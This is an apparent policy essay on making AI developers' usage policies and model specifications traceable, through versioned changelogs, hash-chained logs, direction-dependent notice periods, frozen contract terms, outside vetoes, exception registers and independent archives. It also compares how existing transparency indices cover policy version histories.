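Six companies have agreed to outside audits without a statute. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September.

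Under the accord, companies could have auditors more than three years before the date in California's abandoned proposal. But they must hire the auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so it is not yet clear what the auditors will check. Gallagher warns that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework, because the framework was designed to be easy to meet.

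The accord may become more important if Congress overrides the state laws, as the White House recommended in March 2026. According to Gallagher, those recommendations included no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification. An auditor with access to internal guidance could find that a company had reinterpreted a rule without changing its text, but outsiders would learn this only if the auditor or the company published the finding.

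## Designs for changelogs, notice periods and fixed commitments

California, New York and the EU do not require AI developers to keep a public history of their usage policies and model specifications. Seven remedies could partly fill this gap, but each misses some kinds of unannounced changes, and a determined developer could get around any of them.

### A versioned public record

The basic remedy is a public record of every version. The developer posts the complete text of each version at a permanent address, with its posting and effective dates, and keeps it online after a newer version replaces it. The developer also publishes a machine-readable diff, gives a reason for each change, and labels each change that tightens or loosens the rules.

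Companies outside AI development already do much of this. GitHub keeps its site policies in a public repository, where anyone can see each edit, and promises at least 30 days' notice of material changes. In April 2021 it proposed new malware rules in the repository and took comments for about a month. Security researchers objected that the draft could ban legitimate research, and the final text expressly allowed tools with both defensive and harmful uses. Meta publishes a dated list of versions for each of its community standards (its rules on what people may post) and marks the wording that changed.

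Someone still has to read and interpret a diff. When Meta relaxed its hate speech rules in January 2025, Open Terms Archive analysed the new text within hours of a public statement, according to its *Impact Statistics*. French news outlets reported how far the rollback went.

Labeling each update as loosening, tightening or both would help in part, if developers could not stretch the labels' meaning. A change loosens a policy if it permits any use that the old text prohibited, and tightens it if it prohibits any use that the old text permitted. An update that adds a ban on voice fraud and drops one on tenant screening therefore needs both labels. In a model specification, lowering a rule's level of authority would count as loosening.

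Each rule should also have a permanent number. Software could then report, for example, that rule 31 had moved from the list of banned uses to the list of uses that need approval, which sentence-matching software would miss.

An invented changelog entry might look like this:

**Usage policy, version 14.** Posted February 1, 2027. Replaces version 13, which stays online. Comments on looser rules close March 3.

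| Rule | Old text | New text | Label | Takes effect | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | "Do not track people without their consent." | "Do not track people unlawfully." | Looser | April 2 | Customers want to help search for missing people |
| 47 | None | "Do not imitate the voices of bank staff to obtain money." | Stricter | February 1 | We found a fraud campaign on January 28 |
| 31 | "No gambling apps", in the usage policy | Same words, in the rules on games | Moved, equally binding | April 2 | Puts all rules on games together |
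| 8 | "No medical advice" | Unchanged | New reading, looser | April 2 | We will stop applying this to pharmacists' dosage calculators |

A press release could have described the change to rule 12 as a clarification. A reader who sees the old and new texts alongside the reason for the change can object that searches for missing people justify a narrow exception but not permission for all lawful tracking.

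The record should take little work to produce, since someone at the company has presumably compared the two texts before approving the new one. But the developer fills it in, so staff can leave out a new interpretation that outsiders cannot see, or give a reason as uninformative as the one OpenAI gave when it deleted its military ban. A false label could at least expose the company to a deception claim.

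### Proof that nobody rewrote the record

A developer that hosts its own archive could quietly alter an old version. Hashes, the short codes computed from a file's contents, make this detectable if the code for each version also depends on the code before it:

code of version n = H(code of version n − 1, text of version n)

H is the function that computes the code. In a toy example, H multiplies the previous code by 7, adds a number derived from the new text, and keeps the last three digits. The first version's code is the number derived from its text. Suppose the developer publishes three versions and later rewrites the second, changing its number from 655 to 601.

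| Version | Number from the text | Original code | Code after the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | 655, later 601 | 7 × 412 + 655 = 3,539, so 539 | 7 × 412 + 601 = 3,485, so 485 |
| 3 | 238 | 7 × 539 + 238 = 4,011, so 011 | 7 × 485 + 238 = 3,633, so 633 |

A customer who noted the code 011 when version 3 appeared can recompute the chain from the texts now online, get 633, and know that something in the history has changed. With only three digits, a forger could easily find another text that produces the same code. The standard function SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible codes (about 10⁷⁷), too many for such a search to succeed in practice.

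Repositories like the one for OpenAI's Model Spec already link their versions this way. But the owner can replace the entire chain, and only someone who kept an old code will notice. Someone other than the owner therefore has to keep the latest code. A timestamping service can also sign the code and the current time, as evidence that the text existed by then.

An append-only log is stronger because it accepts new entries but keeps all the old ones, and outsiders repeatedly check that its latest version extends the earlier versions they saved. Certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, record their certificates in such logs, and since 2018 Google's Chrome browser has rejected new certificates that lack proof of logging. A developer's contract could similarly make a policy change binding only once it is in the log.

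None of this proves that customers saw the logged text, that staff applied it or that the stated reason was true. A developer could log a code and withhold the text for a month, or show customers one chain and researchers another until somebody compared the two. The method is nearly free, but it guards against forged archives, which are a rare problem. In the documented cases, the problem was an uninformative announcement or an unpublished rule.

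### Notice periods that depend on direction

A single notice period for all changes would be too long for some and too short for others. If criminals are using a model for a voice fraud that costs victims $20,000 a day, 30 days' notice of a ban would cost victims $600,000. But an immediate ban would cost honest customers the same amount if it also applied to 50 legitimate businesses that each lose $400 a day for the 30 days they need to switch models.

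Urgent bans should take effect immediately but be narrow, and they should expire after 60 days unless the developer confirms them through the normal procedure. This time limit discourages developers from calling ordinary restrictions urgent. Other restrictions could require 30 days' notice, or longer if customers must rebuild a product.

Developers could announce relaxations 60 days before they take effect and accept public comments for the first 30, since journalists and advocacy groups need time to notice the changes and alert the people at risk. Some relaxations are urgent. For example, a ban on drug-related content might be blocking a service that prevents overdoses. The developer could give that service a temporary, published exception during the comment period.

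Developers do not have to act on the comments they receive. GitHub revised its malware rules after objections, but Facebook went ahead with its plan for AI conversations and advertising despite protests from 36 organisations. Requiring developers to publish a reply to the main objections would at least put their reasoning on record.

A notice period should start only when the full text of the change and any guidance needed to follow it are public. In July 2025 YouTube gave 13 days' notice of a change to its rules on which videos can earn money, and creators had to remove non-compliant content before the change took effect. According to Open Terms Archive, YouTube issued clarifications for creators only four days before the deadline.

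Notice periods don't help when staff have already stopped enforcing a rule. A developer could also change the model first and announce the matching policy later.

### Terms frozen for the length of a contract

A customer can avoid most surprises if the contract attaches a dated copy of the usage policy and keeps it in force until renewal. For example, when a business customer buys or renews a Microsoft subscription, the data protection terms current at that time apply until the subscription ends, with exceptions such as new features. An AI contract would also need exceptions for legal duties and urgent misuse.

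The developer's main cost is keeping several policies in force at once. If it revises its policy every R months and sells contracts lasting L months, the number of versions in force can reach

L / R + 1.

With revisions every six months, one-year contracts can leave three versions in force at once, and three-year contracts can leave seven. Staff reviewing a suspected violation must first find out which version applies.

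Frozen terms would have protected the tenant-screening firm in the earlier example from an overnight ban. But they can be bad for outsiders, because a customer who signed under a permissive policy keeps its permissions after the developer tightens the rules for everyone else. They also don't stop the developer from changing the model. A customer who cares about the model's behaviour also needs a pinned model version and a promise that the developer will keep running it.

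A developer can avoid the freeze by selling only monthly contracts or by reserving the right to cancel on short notice. Small customers usually cannot refuse such terms, though large ones can.

### Commitments that need outside consent

Companies can abandon voluntary commitments whenever they want. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached dangerous thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), which reported on the index, observed that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable alternative.

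A developer could make a few commitments harder to abandon by giving an outside body a veto over weakening them. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet domain names, accepted such a limit in 2016. Its board cannot amend certain fundamental bylaws without the approval of a separate body representing groups such as network operators and internet users. Changes to OpenAI's Model Spec need approval from a broad group of people, but the process is internal to OpenAI. Management may be able to override internal checks. OpenAI's leadership has the power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power.

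A contract could give the veto legal force. The woman tracked by a data broker in the earlier example had no agreement with the developer, but a privacy charity could sign one. The developer would promise to keep its ban on tracking for three years unless the charity agreed to a change. The charity would have to give something in return, such as a licence to display its certification mark. Because the charity would lose no money if the developer broke the promise, the contract should let it ask a court to enforce the ban.

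The outside body also needs to see internal guidance. In 2021 Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on posts, examined the removal of an Instagram post about the prison conditions of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. The company discovered that an internal exception should have allowed the post. It had failed to carry the exception over to a new review system in 2018, and nobody had noticed for three years.

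A veto can also block sensible corrections, so it suits a few firm rules better than a whole policy. The developer may try to appoint friendly members to the outside body that holds the veto, or leave the protected document in place and put its real rules in another. The veto should therefore cover replacing the document as well as editing it. Even with such a veto, an honest outside body might have accepted Anthropic's argument that it could not keep its pause commitment while competitors pressed ahead.

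### Counting private exceptions

Developers could publish the number and kind of their private exceptions without naming customers. There is a partial precedent in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, for which Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked 13 developers whether they offered anyone specialised access to their models. Only Amazon and IBM disclosed this, and they gave the numbers of users in universities, industry, nonprofits and government to one significant figure.

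An entry in a register of exceptions might read: "Rule 22, battlefield management. Waived for 1 to 9 government customers since 2026. Human approval of targets still required." The range protects a customer who would be easy to identify from an exact count. US law already lets technology companies use ranges to report how many secret national security demands they receive. A developer could omit the remaining safeguards from the entry if they were classified, but should say so.

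The register should give a range for the number of people with access as well as the number of customers, because a single contract might cover an entire defence ministry. It should also include informal waivers, where the developer knows that a customer is breaking a rule and lets it continue. These are the easiest exceptions to hide, and only an auditor or an employee is likely to find them. Securities law covers informal waivers of executives' codes of ethics in the same way.

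### An archive in independent hands

A regulator or nonprofit could keep its own copies of a developer's policies, so that access to old versions would not depend on the developer. Open Terms Archive's French collection, which covers 259 documents from 122 services, shows that this can work on a modest scale. Open Terms Archive lists the French foreign ministry and the consumer group UFC-Que Choisir as backers of the collection. According to the project's *Impact Statistics*, a French consumer group noticed that a service had removed a mandatory clause and got it reinstated.

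Filing can also be compulsory. A 2009 US law requires larger credit card issuers to send their agreements to a federal regulator every quarter for publication in an online database. Quarterly filing would miss about two-thirds of changes that are reversed after 30 days. In 2015 the regulator also suspended the filings for a year while it worked on a new submission system. Developers should have to file each change with an AI archive when they make it, and the archive should also capture the live pages to compare them with the filings.

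To compare many companies, researchers need bulk downloads as well as a page for each document. An official archive could also hold material that developers do not publish, such as system prompts and lists of exceptions. Approved researchers could study this material confidentially, and the archive could release it after two years. The EU's AI Office already receives system prompts under the Code of Practice, so the extra burden there would be small. Protecting the collection would be harder, because foreign governments and competitors would want to steal it.

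### What transparency indices ask

Published ratings could encourage developers to adopt these measures without a law, but current indices barely cover the history of usage policies.

The most relevant questions come from Ranking Digital Rights, which rates technology companies on their published policies. Its *F2(a). Changes to terms of service* covers whether a company promises to notify users directly of all changes, how and how far in advance it will do so, and whether it keeps a public archive or changelog. In the 2020 results, published in *F2a. Changes to terms of service*, Kakao and Samsung led the digital platforms with 75%, while Facebook scored 34%, Google 33% and Amazon 13%. Google Search had an archive or changelog, but Facebook disclosed none for its main service.

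The organisation published its latest index in April 2025, its first in three years, with the press release *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025). The method and questions were the same as in 2022 (*Score changes since 2022*). In the *Data Explorer*, Microsoft leads with 50%, followed by Alphabet with 49% and Meta with 47%. Companies average 37% on "user agency", a group of questions that covers notice of changes but also matters such as access to personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the index.

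The index by Wan and colleagues covers AI developers and includes a question about changelogs for models, not policies. The question does little to distinguish good practice, because all 13 companies passed, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest overall score at 14 out of 100. Six of the 13, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, had no published system for numbering and retiring model versions. The average overall score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, adds that 30% of the companies the project contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74%.

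In rating nine AI companies, the Future of Life Institute looked for dated version histories of model specifications and system prompts. By its cut-off date of June 3, 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a detailed specification, and only Anthropic and xAI had published system prompts. Meta had promised a specification. xAI's public prompts dated from December 2025, and Anthropic's still left out the descriptions of Claude's tools.

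| Index | Question closest to policy versions | Latest result |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking Digital Rights, 2025 | Notice of changed terms, with an archive or changelog | 37% on the wider "user agency" group |
| Wan and colleagues, 2025 | Changelog for the model | 13 of 13 companies pass |
| Future of Life Institute, 2026 | Version histories of specifications and system prompts | Information sharing: B+ for Anthropic, B− for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, D+ or lower for the other six |

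Each reviewer chose how to weight the ten indicators combined in the letter grades, so Anthropic's B+ is not a grade for its version histories. In 2026, the nonprofit coalition Partnership on AI tracked four other practices, including sharing usage information and reporting incidents, but none concerned policy versions.

A better test would be for a reviewer to pick a random date in the past two years and search the developer's own site for the usage policy in force on that date. The reviewer could then take the latest change that loosened the policy and check whether the announcement mentioned it. Archived copies would let anyone verify both results.

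### The developers' objections

The exception for urgent bans largely addresses developers' reasonable concern that fixed procedures would slow their response to abuse, because it lets them act first and explain afterwards. Developers could also suspend accounts under existing rules on fraud or illegal conduct without changing the policy.

A second worry is that detailed records would guide attackers. Publishing the old and new wording of a usage policy reveals little, because both texts were public. The reasons for a change are more sensitive, because a statement such as "we found that the model gives this answer if asked in this way" also tells attackers what to ask. A developer could withhold such details for 90 days and publish the rest. It can also describe how it enforces its rules without revealing what triggers a review. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, explaining that repeated violations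 could lead to a warning, a suspension or a ban. Wan and colleagues found its equivalent account for the later o3 model much less detailed. They also found that eight of the 13 developers, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed how they protect models from theft, even though those two cite security as a reason for withholding other information. The worry is stronger for system prompts, because their exact wording may help someone get round them, although Anthropic and xAI publish theirs.

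The most serious objection is that developers will write vaguer promises if each change to a precise one brings scrutiny. Anthropic's undemanding compliance framework suggests that some will. One reply is to attach no penalty in the basic record to loosening a rule, so that a developer would only have to explain the change. Another is to measure vagueness. OpenAI considers a specification good if one reader can write an answer that another recognises as clearly inside or outside the rules. Reviewers could apply the old and new versions of a policy to the same 100 invented uses. If they agreed with each other on 90 uses under the old version and 70 under the new, the developer would have made its policy less precise, however it described the edit in the changelog. This would not help with a developer that had never written a precise rule, but large customers could demand one before signing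 a contract.

### Remedies against forms of drift

The table assumes the developer follows each remedy honestly. "Partly" means the remedy works only for some people or some rules, or only with the addition shown.

| Remedy | Unannounced edit | Incomplete summary | Moved rule | New reading | Private exception | Changed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versioned record | Yes | Yes | Yes, with permanent rule numbers | Partly, if staff record it | No | No |
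| Hashes and append-only log | Partly, exposes later rewriting | No | No | No | No | No |
| Notice by direction | Yes | Partly, if each change has a label | Partly, if it covers all documents | Partly, if staff announce it | No | No |
| Frozen terms | Partly, protects that customer | Partly, protects that customer | Partly, protects that customer | Partly, gives the customer a text to cite | No | Partly, with a pinned model version |
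| Outside consent | Partly, for protected rules | Partly, for protected rules | Partly, for protected rules | Partly, with access to internal guidance | Partly, if waivers need consent | No |
| Register of exceptions | No | No | No | No | Yes, by number and kind | No |
| Independent archive | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it holds both documents | Partly, if it receives internal guidance | Partly, if it receives contracts | Partly, if it receives system prompts |
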